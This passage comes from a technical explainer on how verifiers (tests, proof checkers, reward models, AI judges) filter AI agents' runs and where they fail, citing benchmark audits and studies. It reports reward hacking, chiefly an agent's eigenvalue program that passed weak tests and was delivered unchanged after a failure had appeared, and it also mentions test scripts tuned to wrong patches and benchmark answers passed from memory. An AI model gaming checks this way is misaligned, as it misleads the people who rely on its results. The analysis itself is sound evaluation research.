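One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42 to 83 percent. From the third run on, an acceptance is more likely to be wrong than right. If the loss from a wrong delivery equals the gain from a correct one, the system should therefore stop after two runs. If the loss is twice the gain, one run is best, and above about five times the gain, it is better not to use the agent at all. In Stroebl and colleagues' own calculation, the best number of runs is zero for almost every model when the loss is ten times the gain.

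These models date from 2024 or earlier, and an f of 25 percent is far too high for unattended use. A stronger agent with better tests could justify many more runs. But if f is above zero, the agent cannot solve some of the tasks, and wrong deliveries are harmful, another run will at some point do more harm than good.

### Why stronger models can have both more and fewer false positives

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more false positives, measured as the share of passing programs that are wrong, or one minus the precision. Iyengar reanalysed the programs they released and found that the false-positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval+, f goes from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small early chat model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Both results can be true because the two rates have different denominators.

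Suppose that a weak model succeeds on 10 percent of its runs and a strong one on 90 percent, and that the tests accept every correct program. If f is 1.5 percent for the weak model and 31 percent for the strong one, then 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. The strong model's passing programs are more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each wrong one is about twenty times as likely to pass.

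f is probably higher for the strong model because its remaining mistakes are subtle. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test will catch, while a strong model's may fail only on an empty list. If the agent is upgraded and the tests stay the same, precision will therefore be lower than the old error rates predict. In the example, the strong model's precision was 96.7 percent, whereas an f of 1.5 percent would have made it 99.8 percent.

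For verifiers that give a score, adjusting the pass mark can remove this effect, but a fixed set of tests has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are trained to score an answer's quality or correctness. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90 percent of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would give.

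### Delivering the top-scoring run

Selecting the run with the highest score avoids having to choose a pass mark, and the system always delivers something. It also changes the limit set by verifier errors. With many runs, the winner comes from the very top of the score range, so the limit depends only on the verifier's precision there.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and a verifier gives each run a low, high or top score. Of the correct runs, 10 percent score low, 88 percent high and 2 percent top. Of the wrong runs, 90 percent score low, 8 percent high and 2 percent top. If the system delivers any run that scores high or top, then t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, and success rises to 90 percent as runs are added and stays there. If it always delivers the run with the best score, breaking ties at random, success is 86 percent with six runs, 78 percent with twenty and 56 percent with a hundred. More runs make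 a top score more likely, and half of the runs with top scores are wrong, so success eventually falls to about 50 percent, no better than choosing a run at random.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out the general case. Every possible pass mark gives a verifier one pair of rates, f and t. Plotting t against f for all pass marks produces the ROC curve, which typically starts at zero for both, where the mark is so high that nothing passes. Dorner and colleagues prove that success on a task depends only on p and the shape of this curve. In the long run it approaches

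mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the curve at its starting point. The slope is the ratio t/f among the highest scores, so this is the precision formula again, and 99 percent still requires a ratio of 99 at p = 0.5. If some correct runs score higher than any wrong run ever does, the limit is 100 percent.

The rest of the curve affects only how quickly success rises at first, so results from a few runs do not show where success will level off. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any success rates observed up to some budget, some verifiers consistent with those rates eventually reach 0 percent and others reach 100 percent. If the curve's slope never rises, success cannot decline, but it may stay at its present level or rise to 100 percent. On one grade-school mathematics problem, several real verifiers gave nearly the same results with few samples but quite different results with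 many.

They also found that, under weak assumptions about the curve, drawing runs until one exceeds a fixed pass mark succeeds more often than taking the best of n for the same average number of runs. Both methods have the same limit. Best-of-n selection is still faster when its runs happen in parallel.

An overall accuracy figure can also overstate how well a scoring verifier selects runs. The system only compares runs on the same task, but a verifier may look accurate because it gives higher scores to easy tasks. For the software agent above, a randomly chosen correct patch outscored a wrong one 79 percent of the time when Iyengar pooled all issues, and 75 percent of the time within a single issue. Choosing the patch with the highest score still worked better than any fixed pass mark Iyengar tried, with two to sixteen runs.

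Results vary by subject. Iyengar also tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, the answers selected by this score were correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for those selected by AI judges, which are general language models prompted to assess an answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score reached about 43 percent, while a single call to an AI judge for each answer reached 46 to 49 percent.

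Scoring errors do even more harm when a system uses scores to decide which partial attempts to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model write solutions step by step, scored the partial solutions after each step and kept only the best. This method found more correct answers than ordinary sampling when it produced one finished solution per problem, but fewer when it produced 32. The shortfall was about 5 to 10 points on easy school problems and 20 to almost 30 on harder ones. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches guided by one type of verifier, the verifier had at some step ranked a promising partial solution too low to keep. The losses were larger on kinds of problems absent from the verifier's training.

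### Delivering the most common answer

Voting needs no separate verifier. The agent answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most common answer. This works when correct runs agree and wrong runs give different answers from one another.

If there are only two possible answers, voting helps when p, the chance that a single run is correct, is above one half and hurts when it is below. At p = 0.6, the majority of seven runs is right 71 percent of the time. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 29 percent of the time with seven runs and 17 percent with 21, although at least one of the seven runs is correct 97 percent of the time.

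With more possible answers, the correct one only needs to be more common than any other. If an agent is right 40 percent of the time, the correct answer will win the vote in the long run if the most common mistake accounts for 35 percent of answers, but lose if that mistake accounts for 50 percent. When a wrong answer is the most common one, more runs make it more likely to win. As the number of runs grows, success on a set of problems approaches the share on which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit that Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

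| Model and problems | One answer | Most common answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | about 43% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | about 27% | 45% | 88% |

The MATH figures for voting and coverage come from Iyengar, and the other figures in the last two rows come from Bay and Yearick. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. Voting is more accurate than a single answer in every row, but on MATH it still gets more than half of the problems wrong, even though the model produced a correct answer to nearly all of them. Coverage was measured over 10,000 attempts per problem in the first two rows and 256 in the third.

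Voting levelled off at about 64 answers per problem on MATH-500. The 256 answers to a typical problem were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among only about thirteen different answers. The small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of these problems. More than half of its successes by vote therefore came from problems that it usually got wrong, but where its wrong answers varied enough for the correct one to win.

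Most agent work doesn't produce identical answers that can be counted. Seven patches for the web shop's tax bug will all be different code, even if they all work. A program could run the patches on the same orders and group those that charge the same totals. But if the bug report leads most runs to the same misunderstanding, the largest group will be wrong.

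## Tests, reference comparisons and proof checkers

Most values of t and f in the previous section were assumptions. For a verifier that runs a program or checks a proof, the real values depend on which cases the check covers and whether it enforces requirements that weren't part of the task.

### What a test suite checks

A test, such as the web shop's, runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a patch normally has to pass all of them. Passing shows that the program gives the expected results on those inputs, on the machine that ran the tests, but we can only infer that it also works on other inputs.

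Most software projects already have a test suite, but buggy code usually passes it, or someone would have noticed the bug earlier. The suite can therefore show only that a patch hasn't broken something else. SWE-bench adds tests for the repair itself. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has tests that fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed, and regression tests that pass both before and after the fix. The agent sees neither set, so it can't write code that handles only the tested inputs.

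The tests for the repair come from the developer who originally fixed the bug and added them along with the fix. When a company gives an agent a new bug, no such tests exist because nobody has fixed it yet, so a person or a model has to write them.

### Wrong patches that pass

A wrong patch passes the tests if it fails only on cases they don't cover. In one SWE-bench task, the web framework Django has to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

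Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found this case while using GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote new tests, then added more for lines of code that were relevant to the official fix but that those tests didn't run. A test can run a line without detecting a wrong result, so in the second stage the model wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, then added tests to reject them. The first-stage tests caught at least one wrong patch on 198 of the 500 tasks, and the tests from both stages together did so on 251.

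The researchers collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 percent). The top agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, but its tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 newer patches. A recount may therefore find few errors only because its added tests are weak.

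These figures give a rough estimate of f if we assume that the new tests are right and that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong. The top agent's success rate is then 62.2 percent. Per hundred tasks, it made 37.8 wrong patches and the original tests accepted 16.6 of them, so f is 44 percent and t/f is about 2.3. At this success rate, 99 percent precision would require a t/f of 60.

On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests initially required details specific to the official fix. Yu and colleagues found these problems by inspection and corrected them before the final count. Some of the remaining rejections are still debatable. For example, the missing conversion in Django wouldn't affect a site whose database password is already text. But when the researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete repairs, both of which are harder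 to excuse.

A patch can also fail because it makes extra, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4 percent of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to such changes. It also found that scores are noticeably inflated when graders run only the test files that the developer changed for the official fix. Running the whole suite is an easy improvement, but some patches that pass every developer test are still wrong.

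### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject a correct patch because it differs from the solution their author had in mind. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary says that all of the 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions.

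One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer chose and the task description doesn't include. A patch that does the same job but names the function differently fails before the tests check anything. Another task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

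The 138 problems were chosen because o3 often failed them, so they aren't a random sample. Even if every other problem were sound, the 82 or so faulty ones would make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Models can sometimes pass such tests because they have memorized the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information from Django's release notes about when the parameter was introduced.

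OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent are broken. Some tasks have overly strict tests, some have misleading descriptions, and some have tests that let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers chose tests that pass incomplete work as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI agents. The best models pass 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

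False rejects of this kind harm best-of-n selection more than the formulas with a fixed t suggest. If a verifier rejects one correct run in ten at random, another run soon makes up for it. If it rejects every normal solution on one task in ten, the average t is the same, but more runs will not help on that task. Worse, any run it does accept there is probably wrong or matches an unstated requirement by luck. False accepts also repeat across runs, because every run is checked by the same test with the same missing cases.

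The setup used to run tests and read their results can cause correct work to be rejected or incorrect work to be accepted. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for instance when a test needs network access. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) discarded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

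### Tests written by a model

When a new task has no tests, a model can write them from the task description. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests to choose among patches. Each of ten runs produces a patch and a script that tries to reproduce the bug. The script should report an error on the original code and none on the patched code. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts. A model then writes further tests to distinguish these three and picks one.

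With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, at least one of the ten patches was correct, as judged by the benchmark's tests, on 69.8 percent of the tasks. A random choice among the ten would have scored 45.8 percent. The system chose a correct patch on 57.4 percent of the tasks, which is about half of the possible gain over random choice. In another experiment, the model chose among patches from five different systems, without the vote. It scored 66.2 percent, where a random choice would have scored 60.9 and a perfect one 80.8, so it captured about a quarter of the possible gain.

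Voting by tests is weak partly because most tests don't affect the result. A test that every patch passes or every patch fails leaves the ranking unchanged. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that typically fewer than 20 percent of model-written tests can separate correct from incorrect patches. Some tests are "toxic", meaning that incorrect patches do better on them than correct ones. If only two tests in ten affect the ranking and one of them is toxic, they cancel out.

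Testing can also be circular when the same model writes both the solution and its tests. Suppose an agent reads the web shop's bug report and wrongly concludes that the tax is incorrect only when the new address is in another country. It fixes that case and writes a test for it, which passes. If other runs misread the report in the same way, their tests will agree too, and the vote will favour the mistake. CodeMonkeys also lets the model revise its test script while it works on the patch. This is useful because some scripts report an error whatever the code does, but the model can also adjust the script to suit a wrong patch.

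Yin and colleagues measured how well models write verifiers given only the task and its environment. They used 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing the state of a simulated service or editing code, and ran each verifier on a hidden set of valid and invalid solutions. The table gives results for six of the 19 models. The precision is for one run per task at a success rate of 50 percent. The values of f are upper limits because they include invalid solutions on which the verifier crashed or gave no answer.

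| Model that wrote the verifiers | t | f, at most | Precision, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 3.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 4.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 5.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 16.8% | 80.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 10.5% | 66.8% |

The best of these would help filter runs, but they fall well short of 99 percent. The invalid solutions include ordinary errors and deliberate attacks that the researchers constructed, so the rates could differ on an agent's own mistakes.

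All 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, 88 to 96 percent of the false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In one task, an agent has to process a customer's credit card application and may look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted actions left out this lookup, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution didn't include the lookup either, so testing the verifier on that solution couldn't reveal the mistake.

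A verifier that rejects everything fails safely, because the task then goes to a person. Testing it on one solution known to work also exposes the fault easily. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two verifiers for a task that involved exchanging a purchase, each in a different agent framework. In one, it carried out the exchange itself, recorded the resulting state and wrote a verifier that accepted all nine valid solutions. In the other, it relied on an exchange it had never successfully carried out, and its verifier accepted none of them. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid solutions.

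One working solution doesn't show that a verifier accepts other valid approaches, so Yin and colleagues recommend testing the verifier with several. For a new task, somebody has to produce these solutions first.

### Comparison with a reference program

If a trusted program already does the same job, perhaps too slowly or in an old programming language, it can supply the expected results. The verifier gives both programs the same input and compares their outputs, either exactly or within a tolerance. Nobody has to work out the answers by hand, so the verifier can try thousands of inputs. The web shop could use its old checkout as a reference for orders whose address never changes, because the repair shouldn't affect them.

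If the new program is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that N randomly chosen inputs all miss the fault is

(1 − q)^N.

A verifier needs about 4,600 random inputs to have a 99 percent chance of catching a program that fails on one input in a thousand. This calculation applies only to inputs like those the verifier draws, so a fault that appears only for very large orders may never show up if every test order is small. Comparing outputs with those of a reference program also accepts any mistake that both programs share, and rejects correct outputs if the task has several right answers and the reference gives a different one.

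A task may also set a target for a measured quantity such as running time. The verifier times the program on a fixed workload and accepts it if it is fast enough. This measures the program's speed on that workload and machine but does not check whether its answers are right. Timings also vary between runs, so selecting the fastest run favours lucky measurements. If seven programs are equally fast and their measured times vary with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the fastest reading will on average be about 7 percent below the true time. Timing the selected program again gives a fairer figure.

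### An eigenvalue program with full marks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a Terminal-Bench task where a correctness check and a timing test both missed a fault. Given a square matrix A with up to ten rows, the program has to find its dominant eigenvalue λ, the one of largest magnitude, and an eigenvector v, so that

Av = λv.

The program also has to be faster than a reference program that uses NumPy, a standard numerical library. The tests check that v satisfies the eigenvalue equation within a small tolerance. They don't compare v with the reference's answer, because any nonzero multiple of v is an equally good eigenvector and the comparison would reject correct programs.

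An agent sped up the case of two-by-two matrices with a formula. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it used the eigenvector (b, λ − a) whenever b wasn't zero. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only about 16 significant digits. If λ and a are huge and almost equal, the difference between them disappears. Sun and colleagues' verifier, an AI system that runs its own checks, found a matrix where this happens, with the rounded values

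a = b = −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53, d = 0.93.

The program calculates λ − a as exactly zero and returns the vector (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is then 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0, so Av does not equal λv. An equivalent formula, (λ − d, c), gives a valid eigenvector for the same matrix.

The program received full marks on the official tests. Both correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting value, or seed, so they checked a single matrix for each size from two to ten. The timing test generated another 100 matrices per size but discarded the program's answers without checking them.

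Checking those answers would probably not have helped. The agent tried 500 matrices per size from the same distribution, with entries mostly between −3 and 3, and found no errors. A later trial with entries of very different magnitudes produced a failure on a two-by-two matrix, but the agent delivered the program unchanged. A wider range of test inputs would have done more to catch the fault than a larger number of them. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, the exploitation of a scoring method, but it could also be a genuine attempt at optimisation with a numerical weakness. A user with ordinary matrices might never encounter the fault, but the task asked for a program that works on any real matrix up to the stated size.

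### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Automatic grading of short-answer mathematics problems usually compares the final answer with a key and ignores the reasoning. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Microsoft Research Asia, 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check Llama and Qwen solutions with correct final answers for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts.

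In one solution, the model announced seven steps, carried out none of the calculations and gave the correct answer, 245. In another, it needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It put the sum at 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

Even when the researchers generated up to 256 solutions per problem, a gap remained between accuracy judged by the answer alone and accuracy judged by the whole solution. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problem sets. They inflated coverage more than the score of the solution a reward model selected, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt reaches the right answer, even by luck. The study didn't include models trained to reason at length, so its results may not carry over to current systems.

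Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer matters to anyone who wants a proof or plans to reuse the method, but not to someone who needs only the number. Answer keys exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, so a verifier needs another way to check the answer to a new problem, such as substituting it back into an equation.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker verifies the reasoning itself. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, someone states a theorem in formal notation and the agent supplies a proof in the same notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many.

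Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof because it relies on a small kernel to check proofs, and little else has to be trusted. An agent can find a proof by guesswork or with unreliable software, since the kernel checks the finished proof either way. A bug in the kernel could still let a bad proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and independent programs can check the same proof. The verifier also has to confirm that the agent hasn't added axioms or left a gap, since Lean permits gaps, with a warning, while a proof is in progress.

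Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracle verifiers, which have no false accepts. Because the false-accept rate f is zero, extra runs can only help. A checker may run out of time and reject a valid proof, but the system can then try again. An agent can also have a sound argument in ordinary mathematical prose but fail to turn it into a formal proof.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, the claim that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is less than 1 for every n is false, since the sum is already 13/12 when n is 4. But if the terms are written in Lean as natural numbers, Lean drops the remainder when it divides, so every term becomes 0 and Lean will accept a proof that the sum is less than 1. Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because if a theorem assumes that a natural number is below zero, any conclusion follows.

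Further runs can't correct this kind of error, because they all try to prove the same wrong statement, and they may make the error more likely to go unnoticed. If the intended theorem is false or far too hard for the agent, a run may be able to succeed only if a slip has made the formal version easy. Wang and colleagues describe translating informal statements into formal ones as a significant challenge that limits the use of proof checkers.

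Proofs about software carry the same risk. The web shop could formally specify what its checkout must do and require a proof that the patched code meets that specification. If the specification requires only that the shop charge tax at most once, a patch that never charges tax will satisfy it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications for mistakes like this one, using Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. For a set of known cases, Verus has to prove that the specification allows the correct outputs and rules out the wrong ones. An order with no tax would expose the web shop's mistake if someone had included it among the cases. Like other tests, this method can miss mistakes in cases that nobody thought of, so a person still needs to read the specification, which is often much less work than reading the program and its proof.

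## Reward models, AI judges and agentic verifiers

Most of the work people give to agents has neither a thorough test suite nor a formal specification. Without either, a verifier has to estimate whether a run is correct, usually by reading it, as reward models and AI judges do. An agentic verifier is an AI judge that can also open files and run programs before it decides.

The share of the gap between a single run and coverage that a verifier closes is

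(selected − single run) / (coverage − single run),

where "selected" is the percentage of tasks on which the delivered run is correct.

### Trained reward models

An outcome reward model scores a finished piece of work. To train one for software, developers collect patches that tests have already sorted into right and wrong. They then train a language model to answer yes or no when it sees a problem and a patch. To rank new patches, they ignore the word the model writes and read the probabilities it gives to the two words. The score is

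P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

so a patch with a probability of 0.6 for yes and 0.2 for no scores 0.75. The model only has to read each patch once, which makes this one of the cheapest ways to filter runs.

A process reward model scores each step, such as a line of a calculation or a proposed command, so the system can change course before the run ends. Kwok and colleagues had a language model score several proposals for the agent's next action, and the agent carried out the highest-scoring one. On TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, choosing among nine proposals at every step raised the success rate from 48.7 to 55.7 percent.

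Reward models learn from examples, so their scores can be unreliable on unfamiliar work. Kwok and colleagues compared several reward models trained on robot data with a general model that had no such training. Each model was given two videos of a robot attempting the same task and had to pick the attempt that got further. The general model was right 87.4 percent of the time, and the best trained reward model 81.4 percent. The general model's advantage depended on how the researchers obtained its scores, since its accuracy was only 70.8 percent when it gave ordinary whole-number scores.

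In *SWE-World* (2026), Sun, Song and colleagues trained a reward model to predict test results. It writes a simulated test report for a patch, then gives a 1 if every required test would pass and a 0 otherwise. The system runs it three times on each of eight patches and delivers the patch with the highest average. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. But the reward model's instructions include the official fix and the hidden tests, neither of which exists for a new bug. The result therefore shows how well a model can predict test results without running anything, which is useful for training agents cheaply, but not how well it could choose a patch for the web shop.

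Even with these aids, the reward model makes many mistakes. Its accuracy, precision and recall on a separate set of runs imply a t of 77 percent and an f of about 27 percent. At those rates, its precision would be 74 percent for an agent that succeeds half the time. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict seems to improve the model's accuracy, which in a smaller comparison was 71 percent with the reasoning and 58 percent without it.

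### Comparing runs with an AI judge

An AI judge that gives marks out of five often gives two competent-looking runs the same mark. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues found ties in 27 percent of comparisons between runs. Their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, avoids ties by using the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible marks.

The judge reads the task and two runs, then rates each run on a 20-level scale. Each level is written as a letter so that it is a single token, the unit of text a language model produces. The run's score is the average of all the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Suppose the judge gives both runs a 60 percent chance of level 16, but gives the first a 40 percent chance of level 18 and the second a 40 percent chance of level 12. An ordinary judge would score both runs 16, while this method scores them 16.8 and 14.4.

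The full score averages over repeated readings and several criteria:

R = (1/CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) × g,

where g is a level, p(g) its probability, K the number of readings and C the number of criteria. For software agents, one criterion asks whether the run meets every requirement, another whether the output has the expected form, and the last whether the logs are free of errors.

Kwok and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge scores a correct run higher than a wrong run on the same task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model. Its accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with one reading to 77.5 percent with 16. Judging on a single criterion gave between 75.2 and 76.4 percent, and using all three criteria together gave 78.3 percent.

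One Terminal-Bench task illustrates the effect of finer scores. An agent has to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the correct run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the wrong run, it gave up waiting, added indexes to a copy of the database and used that copy to produce the output for comparison. The indexes could change the order of tied rows, so the comparison was weak evidence that the output was unchanged. The judge usually noticed this problem but described it mildly. The table shows how often each scoring method preferred each run in 100 evaluations.

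| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely mark, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given the right answer about 56 times, so the expected scores are better for choosing a run. However, the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong run. A system that can abstain could send tied tasks to a person, and using expected scores removes that signal.

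With many runs, comparing every pair gets expensive. Kwok and colleagues convert the two scores in each comparison, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, into a preference for run i over run j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j)).

They then hold a tournament. It starts by arranging the runs in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each run appears once in the first position and once in the second. This cancels out any tendency of the judge to favour one position. The k runs with the highest average preference become pivots. The judge compares the pivots with one another and with every other run, and the system delivers the run with the highest average preference over all its comparisons. For N runs, this takes at most

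N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. With 20 runs and three pivots, that is 74 instead of the 190 needed for every pair. In a test with up to 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, the agent's single-run success rate was 52.6 percent. The tournament with three pivots reached 66.2 percent, and comparing every pair reached 67.4.

With five GPT-5.5 runs per task on Terminal-Bench V2, selection raised the success rate from 83.1 to 86.5 percent, a gain of about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one run solved, was 92.1 percent, so selection closed 38 percent of the gap between the original success rate and coverage.

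A pairwise accuracy of 78 percent can overstate how often a judge would pick a correct run, because that run may have to beat several wrong ones. If one correct run faced four wrong ones and the comparisons were independent, it would win all four only 37 percent of the time. Kwok and colleagues' other results suggest that a stronger judge would help a little. GPT-5.5's token probabilities aren't available, so they had it write an assessment of each pair and gave this to Gemini 2.5 Flash to score. With one reading, pairwise accuracy was 80.1 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for GPT-5.5's own scores.

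They also propose using the score to monitor a run in progress, because it tends to rise as the agent works. The rank correlation between score and time was 0.85 in successful runs, but also 0.77 in failed ones. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the run will succeed.

### Rubrics written for each task

An AI judge that forms only an overall impression may miss a specific requirement. A rubric breaks the task into short yes-or-no criteria for the judge to check. For the web shop, a rubric might require the patch to correct the function that adds the tax, leave the discount code alone and handle a second change of address.

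Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rubrics. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it explored the project's code for up to 30 turns and wrote a list of weighted criteria. These covered the choice of what to edit, the requirements in the bug report, the behaviour of the program when it runs, and misconduct such as weakening existing tests. GPT-5 then marked each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), without running the patch. The score is

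S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i,

where s_i is the mark for criterion i and w_i its weight, from 1 for a minor point to 3 for an essential one.

Raghavendra and colleagues generated 16 patches per task with each of two open models and compared several methods of choosing among them. For Qwen3-32B, the rubrics selected a correct patch on 40.6 percent of the tasks, an AI judge that saw only the problem and the patch did so on 37.1 percent, and tests written by Claude did so on 33.6 percent. Choosing the patch whose text was most similar to the others succeeded on 33.2 percent and cost almost nothing. The order was the same for the other model, Qwen3-Coder. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches with it cost 29 cents per task, compared with 52 cents for tests.

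When Claude wrote the rubrics without access to the project's code, scores after selection fell by 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. The choice of grader mattered less. For Qwen3-Coder, the score was 52.6 percent with a small version of GPT-5 as the grader and 55.0 percent with the full model at its highest reasoning setting, a difference close to the margin of error.

Which model writes the rubric matters far more. With rubrics from Claude and other leading models, selection reached about 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder. With rubrics from Qwen3-32B it reached about 43 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for a random choice. Much of the gain came from having a strong model check a weaker one's work. A user with access to Claude could have asked it to write the patches instead, and someone using the strongest agent has no stronger model to write the rubric. LLM-as-a-Verifier is more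 encouraging, because an older model improved selection among GPT-5.5's runs.

Some rubrics contain bad criteria. The official fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics, partly because the criteria were too specific about where to make the change. Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7. Of the criteria these patches failed, GPT-5 classified 54 percent as useful and 46 percent as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. The split is only a rough guide because it comes from one AI model judging another's output.

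One of the patches that passed the tests but scored poorly was for the plotting library Matplotlib. Saving a figure with a smaller plot inside it caused a crash because part of the code received no renderer, the component that draws the figure. The patch prevented the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing, but it didn't fix why the renderer was missing. A rubric can penalise this kind of repair even if the tests don't detect it.

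The table shows selection results on SWE-bench Verified. The single-run score in the first row is an average over three models.

| Agent and verifier | Runs | Single run | Selected | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, LLM-as-a-Verifier | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, rubrics | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder, rubrics | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
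| SWE-World agent, predicted tests | 8 | 55.0% | 68.2% | plotted without a figure | – |

Among these rows, only comparisons within one set of runs, such as rubrics against model-written tests, are evidence of which method is better. Across sets, the agents and the number of runs differ, and a verifier can close the gap more easily for a weak agent, whose mistakes are easier to spot. The reward model in the last row also had the official fix to work from.

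None of the selected scores is close to 99 percent. These systems also never abstain, so they deliver a wrong run on every task they fail.

### Errors that judges share

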